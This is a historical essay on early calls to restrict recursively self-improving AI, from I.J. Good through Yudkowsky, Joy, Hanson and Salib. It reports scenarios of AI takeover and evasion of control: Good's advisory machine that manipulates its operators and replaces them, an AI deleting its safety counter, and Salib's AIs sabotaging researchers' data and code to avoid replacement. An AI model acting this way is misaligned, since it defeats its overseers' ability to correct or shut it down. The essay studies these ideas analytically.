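# Early calls to restrict self-improving AI, from I.J. Good to the 2017 Asilomar Principles

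## I.J. Good's intelligence explosion and the safeguards he asked for

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves its own ability, or its successor's, to make further improvements. The British statistician I.J. Good described such a process in a 1958 lecture and said what he thought people should do about it. In 1965 he wrote that it would bring an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in machine intelligence that would leave human intelligence far behind. Others took up the subject around 2000, chiefly the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2017 the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of guidelines from a conference in California, called for strict safety and control measures on AI that improves itself recursively. None of the main proposals in this period was for an outright ban, and some of the people who made them wanted self-improving AI to be built sooner.

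Plenty of software improves itself without doing so recursively. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, calls a system recursively self-improving only if it "gets better at getting better". One of his examples that falls short is a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. If it rewrote its own code, it might become 20% faster. A second pass might add 3%, and after a few more there would be nothing left to gain. Adding memory to a system doesn't count either, because the system gets no better at improving itself, though a system that engineered a faster type of memory would qualify. Yampolskiy knew of no working recursively self-improving software in 2015.

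### Precursors

Samuel Butler, the earliest writer usually included in this history, called for a ban on far more than AI. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI by the researcher Luke Muehlhauser, writing under his screen name, begins with Butler's *Darwin among the Machines* of 1863. Butler thought that people were building their own successors and that machines would in time hold "the real supremacy over the world". He called for "war to the death", in which people would destroy every machine of every sort. But he described human engineers improving the machines a little every day, rather than machines designing one another.

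In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, the mathematician John von Neumann considered automata that build other automata. He held that below a critical size, each could only produce something simpler than itself. Above that size, the process could become "explosive", with every automaton producing others more complex and more capable than it was. Von Neumann was talking about complexity, and he gave no warning in that passage. Two years later, Alan Turing warned that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

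Good knew Turing well. He was born in London in 1916, joined the codebreakers at Bletchley Park in May 1941, and was the main statistician under Turing and then under two later chiefs, according to the IEEE Computer Society's biography, *Irving John (Jack) Good*. He later worked out more than half the theory for using Colossus, the electronic machine that Bletchley built to break German ciphers. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat writes that the two men discussed intelligent machines at Bletchley and played a lot of chess.

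### The argument of 1965

Good (1965) gives the famous version of the argument in a few lines near the front of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a long paper that is mostly about how the brain stores memory and meaning. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

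Barrat has a point when he complains that people who quote this passage usually drop the condition. Yampolskiy, for example, omits it. Yet the condition is the only safeguard in Good's argument, and it is a strange one, because Good assumes that the builders will have to ask the machine how to control it.

Good answered two objections in the paper. B.V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of merely ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but thought it "fairly probable" that anyone who could build one could achieve ultraintelligence for twice the cost, a figure for which he gave no basis. The second objection came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want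 to lose its job. Good replied that such a machine could still improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it. The paper therefore already describes two forms of recursive self-improvement, in which a machine either builds its successor or rebuilds itself.

Good's premises make it plausible that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. They leave a small gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, while the first such machine would presumably be the work of a great many people, so "far surpass" has to mean surpassing all of them together. The larger gap is that the definition doesn't specify how much better each new machine will be or how long it will take to design. The philosopher David Chalmers later restated the argument as a proof by induction, in which each system produces a slightly more capable one until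 the series reaches superintelligence. Yampolskiy reports that the proof needs an extra assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation.

Whether an intelligence explosion occurs depends on how long each redesign takes, as some invented figures illustrate. If the first redesign takes 8 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns will take less than 16 years in total. But if improvements get harder faster than the machines get better, each redesign might take 1.5 times as long as the last. The first four would then take 8, 12, 18 and 27 years, or 65 years in total, and the fifth would take about 40 more. Each machine would still be better than the one that designed it, as Good's argument requires, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

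If the first redesign takes 8 years and each later one takes *r* times as long as the one before, the first *n* redesigns take 8(1 − *r*ⁿ)/(1 − *r*) years. That total stays below a fixed limit when *r* is below 1 and grows without limit otherwise. A low *r* isn't enough for an intelligence explosion, because the improvements also have to stay large. In Yampolskiy's example of the program that speeds up its own code, they shrink to nothing within a few rounds, however quickly the rounds go by. Good's "double the cost" remark suggests that he expected the early steps to be easy, but he offered no argument about the later ones, and whether they would be easy was still in dispute in 2008.

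### What Good wanted

Good nonetheless wanted the machine built, and his 1965 paper begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." He argued briefly that it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and that it might solve the problems "microbes and men" had created as well as the new ones it would bring. Barrat takes these problems to include the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which is a fair guess about a man writing in the early 1960s, though Good's paper is less specific.

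Good was not certain that an ultraintelligent machine would be beneficial. The economist C.F. Carter had estimated John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning the value could be negative, and that the human race might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

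Good had said more about safeguards in the earlier lecture. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) prints a talk he gave at IBM's research laboratory in December 1958. Most of it is a rather sceptical review of the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. Partway through, Good defines learning in a way that comes close to defining recursive self-improvement. An organisation has a procedure for pursuing its aim, and it learns if it improves that procedure in the light of experience. Its method of improving the procedure is itself a procedure, of "type II", which it can also improve, "and so on".

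Good describes the explosion on the last page of the text. Once there is a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, its owners can set it to designing a better one, and all the problems of science and technology pass to the machines. The outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. Good wrote that this "will depend on how the problem is handled by the machines", and so the important thing was to give them "the aim of serving human beings". He did not explain how. He came closest to a method in the 1965 paper, where he expected instructors to teach the machine by positive and negative reinforcement, much as they would a child. But there he was explaining how the machine would learn, especially the meanings of words, not how it would acquire the right aims. Yudkowsky took up the problem of aims about forty years after the lecture, in his work on "seed AI",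 a first program built to understand and rewrite itself.

Good also suspected, in the same lecture, that no mechanical brain would be of much use until it was near some critical size. If so, the world would pass quickly from having no worthwhile machine to having a large number of excellent ones, and people would have little time to adjust. He wanted more research on simulating intelligence with ordinary general-purpose computers, rather than a slowdown. He argued that this work was "especially important" because it would bring useful results earlier and so lengthen the dangerous transition. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was twenty years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or somewhere between 13 and 30 years.

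In the abstract of *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good repeated his forecast of an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades and suggested starting "an association for dealing with the dangers". His wording is a little milder in the passage of the essay that lukeprog quotes, where he wrote of an association for "considering" the matter. He argued that even if the chance of having the machine soon was small, the repercussions, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He said he raised the subject mainly because he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed "the implications and the safeguards" by 1980.

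No evidence has turned up that anyone acted on the proposal. lukeprog's timeline, which runs to 1993, doesn't include such an association, but this is weak evidence because the timeline lists ideas and arguments rather than organisations. In the next entry after Good's, from 1974, Julius Lukasiewicz repeats the line about human survival depending on the machine and adds that the machine might take over instead. Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, founded in 2000, was perhaps the closest to what Good had in mind, but it came twenty years after his deadline, and nothing suggests that his essay prompted it.

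The same essay explains why people could not rely on switching off the power. In Good's scenario, a machine whose job is to give advice recommends the appointment of its own operators. It suggests paying them well and picks older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it replaces them with robots. Anyone who objects is ridiculed (Good called these latter-day Luddites "Ludditeniks") and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. The switch works throughout, but by the end nobody who might use it can get near it. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of the machines, as they should with politicians.

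The 1970 scenario is hard to reconcile with Good's 1965 condition, which relied on the machine to tell people how to control it. In the scenario, people lose control by following the machine's advice, one sensible-sounding recommendation after another. A machine with good motives would give honest advice about control, but control would then depend on those motives, and somebody would have to get them right before asking for the advice.

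At this stage, Good wasn't sure that losing control would be the worst outcome. He wrote that if unconscious machines took over and people died out, the result would be a complex, apparently pointless "zombie world" with a utility of zero. He preferred that to the many human societies in which most people had lived in misery while a few lived in luxury, because he put the utility of those societies below zero.

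In 1982 Good returned to the question of motives, now as a problem in ethics. Philosophers had worked on ethics for 2,500 years without coming close to a solution, so he asked whether people had to solve it before they could design an adequate ethical machine. One approach that "cannot be ruled out", he suggested in a passage lukeprog reproduces, was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve philosophical problems. This approach shares the docility condition's weakness and has a worse one, because people who have not solved ethics are in a poor position to tell whether the machine's answer is right.

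Good's last known statement on the subject is much darker. The IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, and according to Barrat he submitted a short autobiography, written playfully in the third person, which nobody read out at the ceremony. Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and longtime friend. Barrat is the only source for this story, and he is careless with details elsewhere. He says IBM asked Good about the perceptron in 1960 and dates the idea of an intelligence explosion to talks in 1962, although it already appears in Good's printed lecture of 1959. But he quotes the autobiographical passage at length. In it Good recalls his sentence about the survival of man, places it in the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects" that the word "survival" should be "extinction". He expects the machines to take over, because rivalry between nations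 will keep anyone from stopping them, and he calls people lemmings.

In the 1998 passage, Good gave up the belief that the intelligence explosion would save anybody. He took nothing back about machines designing better machines, and if anything he seems surer that it will happen. Barrat, following Pendleton, introduces the passage more broadly as a change of mind about the intelligence explosion. In 1970 Good had at least mentioned a proposal for "press-button peace" through computerised international cooperation. In 1998 he wrote that competition between countries makes a takeover unstoppable, and he suggested no remedy for it.

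## Yudkowsky's seed AI and his 2001 case against regulation

Yudkowsky tried to work out how to give a machine the right aims, which Good had left unexplained. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes over nearly 300 pages how programmers might build a Friendly AI, an AI whose benevolent goals stay stable as it rewrites itself. Yudkowsky also argued that governments should not interfere in this work.

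Yudkowsky had in mind a seed AI, a term he told a mailing list he had invented (Yudkowsky, 1999). In that exchange, he defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. Its programmers only have to make a first version good enough to start improving itself. In another message, he contrasted this with "weak" self-improvement, such as ordinary learning, in which the process doing the improving never gets stronger. He thought no one could use the record of weak self-improvement to predict how slowly a seed AI would start or how fast it would eventually go.

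In 2001, the Singularity Institute's stated goal was to create a seed AI capable of going beyond human intelligence, and Yudkowsky expected to be the lead researcher once coding began. He was therefore arguing against regulation of work he hoped to do himself. His arguments don't depend on that interest, but it is relevant to his claim that the best researchers should be left alone.

### The takeoff threshold

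Yudkowsky expected a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too fast for people to respond, perhaps in weeks or hours. He thought this was the most likely outcome and the right one to design for. He wanted AI designers to be cautious in the way an engineer is when planning a toll bridge for ten times the expected traffic, rather than the way an accountant is when assuming half of it.

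In Yudkowsky's view, the point at which takeoff becomes possible is "purely a function of" how much computing power the system has and how good it is at rewriting its own code. On this view, the system's goals don't affect when it reaches this point, so a project that has done no safety work can get there as easily as one that has done years of it.

Yudkowsky argued that waiting makes the problem worse. As computers get faster, a cruder AI can start improving itself, and it will improve faster once it starts. Better computers also reduce the skill needed to build an AI, but not the skill needed to work out how to make one Friendly. He therefore wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI of any kind became feasible.

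Yudkowsky's example of inadequate safeguards was Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own heuristics, or rules of thumb. When Lenat switched it on, "the sole safeguard was the impossibility of a hard takeoff". Yudkowsky didn't think in hindsight that Eurisko could have taken off, but he was disturbed that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked whether it could. He contrasted this with the Manhattan Project, where physicists took seriously an alleged three-in-a-million chance that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. This gives the physicists slightly too much credit, since the paper he cites as proof of their care dates from 1946, the year after the first test.

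Eurisko is also poor evidence that takeoff was ever close. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Yudkowsky called its results unprecedented but controversial and perhaps mildly exaggerated, and noted that later AI projects had hardly reused its design.

### Controlled ascent

To keep an AI from reaching the threshold before its programmers had finished the safety work, Yudkowsky proposed controlled ascent, in which the system slows or stops its self-improvement until they have caught up.

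In a primitive system, the mechanism is a counter. Yudkowsky imagines a program resembling Eurisko that adds one to its count whenever it creates or improves a heuristic, successfully adjusts a parameter or makes a discovery. It averages 1,000 of these improvements a day. If it makes 50,000 within 24 hours, it pages the programmers, saves its state and shuts down. It checks the count after every improvement rather than every hour, because it could change a lot in an hour.

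This counter never triggers at 1,000 improvements a day, but triggers after five hours at 10,000 an hour. However, a system could run at a steady 49,000 a day, 49 times its normal pace, without ever triggering it. Yudkowsky's more general version counts every improvement since the programmers last confirmed that all was well, so that system would reach the limit in just over a day. At 1,000 a day, reaching the limit would take 50 days, so the whole team could be away for two weeks without triggering it. At 10,000 an hour, it would still take five hours, unless the programmers were watching and kept giving their approval.

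He thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme, so he added a stage. At 50,000 the system stops trying to improve itself, and it shuts down only if the count still reaches 51,000, perhaps through an automatic learning process. If the first limit had no effect, the last 1,000 improvements would take a day at the normal pace and six minutes at 10,000 an hour.

An AI that can read its own code is harder to stop this way. It might take the counter for a bug and delete it, or notice that its self-improvement has been off for eight hours and wonder why. For a mature AI, Yudkowsky therefore made the pause one of the AI's own goals. In his illustrative values, a further step of long-term growth is normally worth +1000 to the AI. After 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the next step is worth −100, so the AI stops seeking growth and calls the programmers. If growth still continues to 51,000, the value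 drops to −10,000 and the AI goes into stasis until they arrive. The negative values apply only to further growth, so the AI has no reason to undo earlier improvements.

The AI wants to improve itself because it expects improvement to make it more Friendly. But it also believes, because its programmers have told it so, that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it less Friendly. Once its growth gets far enough ahead of that guidance, another step raises the chance of a bad outcome more than the chance of a good one, so further improvement becomes undesirable.

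This protects against little other than honest mistakes. An AI with the wrong goals would have no reason to adopt those values, and Yudkowsky accepted this: "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost." He also saw that an AI that could work out for itself why it should pause would probably be safe at any speed. The pause is most useful for a less developed AI, which can accept the request but would never have thought of it.

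Yudkowsky admitted that the counter also has simpler faults. It can't detect a takeoff that consists of better improvements rather than more of them, and it doesn't help if the system reaches general intelligence within its first 50,000 improvements. The first fault seems more serious, because the counter adds one for every improvement, whether it is a trivial adjustment, a fundamental discovery, or the design of a whole new machine, which is the step Good's argument relies on.

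A pause also gives rivals time to catch up. Yudkowsky wanted any controlled ascent to be quick, so that a project less interested in Friendliness couldn't get ahead, and quicker still if the lead was small. That allows the least caution in the closest races, where people are presumably already most tempted to cut corners. He also doubted that any sensible goal system could justify making the pause permanent. He wrote that he would be "dreadfully, dreadfully nervous" throughout.

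Yudkowsky still thought the counter offered 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort, and said that every recursively self-improving system should have one, even if it wasn't meant to become generally intelligent. Of the recommendations in *Creating Friendly AI*, this one comes closest to a safety rule for the whole field.

### Against regulation

Yudkowsky didn't want a law requiring the counter, or any other law about AI design. Chapter 6 marks regulation and relinquishment (deciding not to develop a technology at all) with a minus sign, and "selective support" with a plus.

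His first reason was that he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be most likely to solve the problems of Friendly AI. A review board could help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and it would also impose its ideas on all the others. This argument relies heavily on talent, but Yudkowsky himself thought that with enough computing power, brute-force methods could match intelligent design, and a project that skipped the safety work would then finish first. In that case, he wrote, humanity might survive ten first-rank projects competing, "but not a hundred". By his own account, then, the leading projects' tendency to have the best researchers would stop protecting people as computers improved.

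He also expected lawmakers to choose bad rules. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", in the spirit of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. He thought a restraint that conflicted with the rest of an AI's mind would need a second restraint to protect it, and then more to stop the AI from reasoning its way around them. He believed even a law based on his own theory would do harm, because politics would replace the free argument he hoped would improve it.

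Yudkowsky also raised the problem of checking compliance, contrasting AI with a rule for self-copying devices in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight Guidelines*. The guidelines came out of a 1999 workshop on molecular nanotechnology, the still hypothetical ability to build things with molecular precision. Under the rule, a device that carries enough information to describe its own manufacture should encrypt the description so that any copying error turns all of it into nonsense. A faulty copy then can't make further copies, so the devices can't evolve. An inspector could verify this encryption fairly easily.

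With more effort, an inspector could also look for some of the structures that Yudkowsky wanted in a Friendly AI. But he saw no way to establish in court whether the programmers had rationalised while teaching the AI, or whether they and the AI had really been working towards the same ends. He compared such a law to one requiring programmers to write modular code, which is divided into separate, self-contained parts. Programmers who didn't understand the idea would write code that looked modular but probably wasn't.

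Yudkowsky concluded that no law could be objectively verifiable in court and also guarantee a Friendly AI. That is probably right, but a guarantee is a very high standard. The encryption rule doesn't guarantee safe nanotechnology either; it prevents one way for things to go wrong. A law requiring an improvements counter could have done something similar for AI, since an inspector could at least check that the counter was there. The law would have been weak, because developers might have cheated by choosing what to count as an improvement, but his argument doesn't show that it would have been useless.

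The Guidelines had no legal force. The Foresight Institute pointed to the US rules on recombinant DNA research, which privately funded laboratories had followed although they didn't have to. It hoped that later versions would be specific enough to enforce, perhaps through random inspections and stiff penalties, but version 4 took the form of scorecards for developers to assess themselves. The workshop participants did not endorse a treaty, and argued that if a ban were 99.99% effective, the remaining 0.01% would develop the technology.

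### Joy's case for relinquishment

Bill Joy, the co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, wanted to go much further. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics were more dangerous than nuclear weapons because their products could copy themselves, and because individuals or small groups could use them without rare materials or large facilities. He thought an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, and that it would be a small step from there to a robot that made "evolved copies of itself". He had spent his career struggling to make software reliable, and he doubted that people would get this right.

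Joy thought that settling other planets would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies they were meant to stop. The remaining option was relinquishment, which for him included limits on the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His model was the American decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally, followed by the international convention of 1972. By his account, the reasoning was that these weapons would take enormous effort to create, but rogue nations and terrorists could then easily copy them. If that is also true of AI, careful countries that invent it first make it easier for reckless ones to get it.

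Joy called verifying compliance "a difficult problem, but not an unsolvable one", and thought it would be hardest where forbidden work looked like legitimate work. Because the new technologies were mostly commercial, inspectors would need access on an unprecedented scale, companies would need new protection for their trade secrets, and scientists would need a code of ethics and the courage to report violations. Joy was also open to smaller measures. A month after his essay appeared, he suggested in a discussion of the Foresight Guidelines that developers be made to carry insurance.

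Yudkowsky objected above all to Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he wrote, it could more easily end world hunger. At best, most countries would adopt a ban while computers kept improving, and AI would come within reach of noncompliant nations, then factions, then a lone hacker in a basement. He wanted to see the world give up nuclear weapons before he would believe in a worldwide retreat from computing. A failed ban would also do damage by driving research into hiding and giving the lead to people who cared less about Friendliness.

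Yudkowsky thought relinquishment appealed to people because they are reluctant to accept any risk they can't eliminate. Suppose one policy has a 5% chance of avoiding a catastrophe and a 95% chance of leaving a 90% risk of it, while another policy carries a 20% risk. He feared that many people would prefer the first, although its total risk is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

Joy had seen the difficulty about "we". He wrote that the future would be much less dangerous if people could agree, as a species, on what they wanted, and he discussed at length the failure to control nuclear weapons after 1945. Yudkowsky also used nuclear weapons as his test and didn't discuss biological ones, which provide evidence for both arguments. Joy's is supported by the United States' decision to give up that whole class of weapons, but the Soviet Union signed the convention banning them and secretly kept a very large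 programme, as Yudkowsky's argument would predict.

Yudkowsky's policy was to pick the technology he liked and try to speed it up. Supporters of Friendly AI could fund it, work on it or persuade other projects to adopt it, and their efforts would count from the start, whereas a ban achieves little until it has enough political power behind it. He wanted AI to come before nanotechnology because he thought a Friendly AI would do more to make nanotechnology safe than the other way round. He also expected safety to add relatively little work, predicting that even a project in a great hurry would spend at least ten times as many programmer-hours on the rest of the AI as on making it Friendly.

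### The call for a worldwide halt

Twenty-two years later Yudkowsky asked for relinquishment himself. His first public call for a worldwide halt seems to be *The Open Letter on AI Doesn't Go Far Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. An open letter had just proposed a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Yudkowsky argued for an indefinite shutdown, with international agreements, limits on computing power and tracking of the hardware. The essay, also posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, allows no exceptions for governments or militaries. It also calls for states to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even in a country outside the agreement. One commenter on the forum objected that attacking a country that never signed a treaty does not enforce the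 treaty.

In 2025 Yudkowsky published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute). They call for an international treaty to monitor all powerful computing hardware, and suggest a threshold as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. They also want to outlaw publishing research into more efficient AI methods. According to The Decoder's article about the book, which has the same title, Yudkowsky said that anything less than an effective treaty would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

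The new proposal avoids his 2001 objection about verification. An inspector would then have had to judge whether an AI was Friendly, but under a halt the inspector looks for large collections of chips, and nobody has to prove in court that any AI is safe. Lawmakers don't have to understand a theory of Friendliness either, so they have less opportunity to write a bad one into law. However, Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a treaty proposal that draws on the institute's research, acknowledges that it is hard to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work, much as Joy had said about verification.

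In 2001 Yudkowsky assumed that computers would keep improving whatever governments did. He now wants governments to control the hardware, which partly answers that point. But his objection that there is no "we" to impose such restrictions still stands. The threat of force might deal with a few countries that refuse to join, but only after the most powerful ones have agreed, and the world has not passed his test of giving up nuclear weapons.

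Yudkowsky has plainly dropped the belief that safety is a small part of the job. In the 2023 essay, as quoted by the Latin Times, he wrote that making superhuman AI safe enough not to kill everyone could take at least half as long as the 60 years people had already spent on AI. This changes the result of his 2001 comparison, which put the total risk at 85.5% for an attempt at avoidance that looked doomed, and at 20% for going ahead. If going ahead means that everyone dies, the 20% rises to nearly 100%, and a halt with a 5% chance of working is the better choice.

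## The foom debate and the first proposals for regulation, 2008 to 2015

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued for several weeks on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared, about how fast a self-improving AI would advance and whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later published the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The answer matters for regulation because a government can do little if a team it hasn't noticed can build such a system in a week.

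### A week or two years

In the debate, Yudkowsky called a hard takeoff "FOOM" and thought it would bring an AI's abilities close to the limits of its hardware. At first he expected it to happen "on a timescale of weeks or hours rather than years or decades", according to a passage quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate. He also expected it to be local, with one AI ending up far smarter than anything else around.

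By the end of the debate, Yudkowsky was less concerned with exactly how fast an AI would improve itself. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he estimated that a 2 GHz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century, and he called that whole range "a narrow window". He wrote that his argument would hold as well if the AI's rise took two years as if it took a week.

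Two years would give anyone who wants to intervene far more time than a week, though the difference may not matter to the argument about which AI ends up in front. Hanson commented that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". Another commenter suggested that the AI might not need secrecy, because anything it did visibly would probably be something people wanted, such as running the best search engine available, and they might not want to destroy it.

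### Hanson's case

Hanson agreed that very capable machines would come and that the world economy might then grow much faster, but he doubted that one small team would get most of the gain. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, and he understood the possibilities of computers years before almost anyone else. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones come from a large community of builders and users.

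Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's work was "not recursive enough". Better tools made the team a little faster, but not fast enough to produce the next round of tools much sooner. He argued that an AI that rewrote its own mind would gain far more from each round. This is a fair reply about Engelbart, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question of how much each round of rewriting would yield.

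Hanson also guessed that an AI going from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude. To do that in a week, it would have to double its capacity about every two and a half hours. Yudkowsky said this wasn't his claim. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years, and that it would then have to improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it could develop nanotechnology. If that improvement took a week, the AI would still double its abilities every 8 to 25 hours.

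Yudkowsky cited humans' complete dominance of chimpanzees, their close relatives, as evidence that such jumps are possible, since a fairly small change in brain design seems to have made an enormous difference. Hanson thought culture explained this better. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge built up over generations, and chimpanzees couldn't copy enough of it to benefit. Yudkowsky also argued that the many visible flaws in human thinking prove there is much room for improvement. Hanson replied that someone can notice that a car's bumper is too heavy without knowing how to make a car.

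The other main dispute was over how easily AIs could share what they learned. Yudkowsky believed that AIs with different designs would find this hard because each would in effect store its thoughts in its own language, so a leader's discoveries would stay with the leader. Hanson expected the designs to converge on common standards, as they had with most technologies, and thought that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups that share their improvements.

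Hanson admired Cyc, a project to enter human knowledge into a computer by hand, and dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that anyone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* points out that this fits badly with the success of deep learning. But large language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing, and Hanson had insisted that an AI would need to inherit "big chunks" of human content. Big companies built these models, not a few people in a basement, which counts against the version of foom that starts with a tiny team. It doesn't show whether one company's lead would grow once AI did most of the work of improving AI.

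The two men debated again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Before the debate, 45 people were for the motion and 40 were against it. Afterwards, 32 were for it and 33 against. About 20 people had become undecided, and Hanson told them they should be undecided.

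### Would an AI want to improve itself?

Both sides assumed that an AI able to improve itself would do so. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most such AIs would have good reasons not to. He starts from the standard case for worrying about AI, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *Superintelligence* (2014). A very capable AI could have almost any goal, and almost any goal would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. It is also hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend, a problem known as alignment. Salib argues that an AI building its own successor would face this problem too.

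Suppose people train an AI to make paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into the right shape. It then uses the same rewards to train a more capable successor, which finds that casting the clips works better and comes to value casting. The successor earns more reward, but it is also a powerful rival to the first AI for the metal. The first AI cannot simply copy its real goals into the successor, because they are spread across billions of parameters that nobody knows how to read.

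The outcome depends on when an AI acquires each of three abilities: improving itself, seeing the danger in doing so, and aligning a successor. Salib thinks seeing the danger is easiest and alignment hardest. If so, an AI would recognise the danger before it could improve itself, and would wait until it had solved alignment. He predicts that progress will level off for a time around human level, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI that could align its successors early would improve itself as far as it could, but alignment would then have to be fairly easy, and people would probably have solved it too.

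This resembles the controlled ascent that Yudkowsky proposed in 2001, but Yudkowsky's pause worked only for an AI that wanted to stay Friendly. Salib's has the advantage that it would appeal to any AI with goals to protect.

It's much less clear that the AI would act on the danger. Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the argument although it was not very good at machine learning research, but an AI that can explain a risk won't necessarily refuse to take it. Self-improvement may not need much self-awareness either. Eurisko revised its own rules of thumb with no notion that it had goals a better version might not share. In 2008 Yudkowsky described the default case as an AI that improves itself haphazardly, with its values drifting, and only later learns how to keep them fixed. Salib considers that order of events unlikely, but concedes that the danger would be moderate or high if it were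 likely.

Refusing to improve itself might also be the worse choice for the AI. Salib observes that people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose an AI thinks a successor it designs itself has a 30% chance of keeping its goals, and one designed by people has a 5% chance. If people are going to replace it anyway, it should improve itself quickly.

Salib acknowledges that people might carry on regardless, or use narrow tools with no sense of their own goals to improve AI. He suggests that AIs might respond by secretly corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code. This is not very reassuring, because an AI that can sabotage the laboratories that made it is already out of control. Salib still wants more regulation to deal with other dangers, such as hacking, deception and the use of AI to make weapons.

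### What the two views implied for policy

Hanson was the one who saw a case for regulation. He thought people building an AI already had strong incentives to keep it from rebelling. But if the AI could do extreme damage, its makers might get much of the benefit while others bore much of the loss, so there might be "some grounds for wider regulation". He thought overconfidence was the most likely cause of failure. If every project took the problem seriously, he expected them to isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow down enough to keep track of progress. He suggested using prediction markets to get the projects to agree on how serious the problem was. He favoured sharing information, or having rivals buy shares in each other, to keep one project from dominating the rest.

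Yudkowsky replied that this degree of caution wouldn't work. An AI would have to make a billion successive changes to itself without altering its values, and nobody had the mathematics to guarantee that. The number of changes explains why he wanted a guarantee. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting the AI's values, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. He didn't think testing could solve the problem, because the AI would later face conditions unlike those in the tests. Hanson asked why tests on a nearly human-level AI would reveal nothing useful about its later values. This was a good question, because tests, like laws, can be useful without guaranteeing anything. The published exchange ends there.

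Yudkowsky (2008) had already explained his preferences in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate:

- **Unanimous:** everyone has to cooperate, because a single defector can ruin the plan. Yudkowsky thought that halting or giving up a technology usually required this, and called it impossible.
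- **Majoritarian:** most of a large group has to go along, as when a legislature passes a law. He put slowing down a dangerous technology here. It might work, given decades of effort and some luck.
- **Local:** a few people with enough talent and money can do it by themselves. Speeding up a technology is local, and he thought it "vastly easier" to raise a hundred million dollars than to bring about a global political change.

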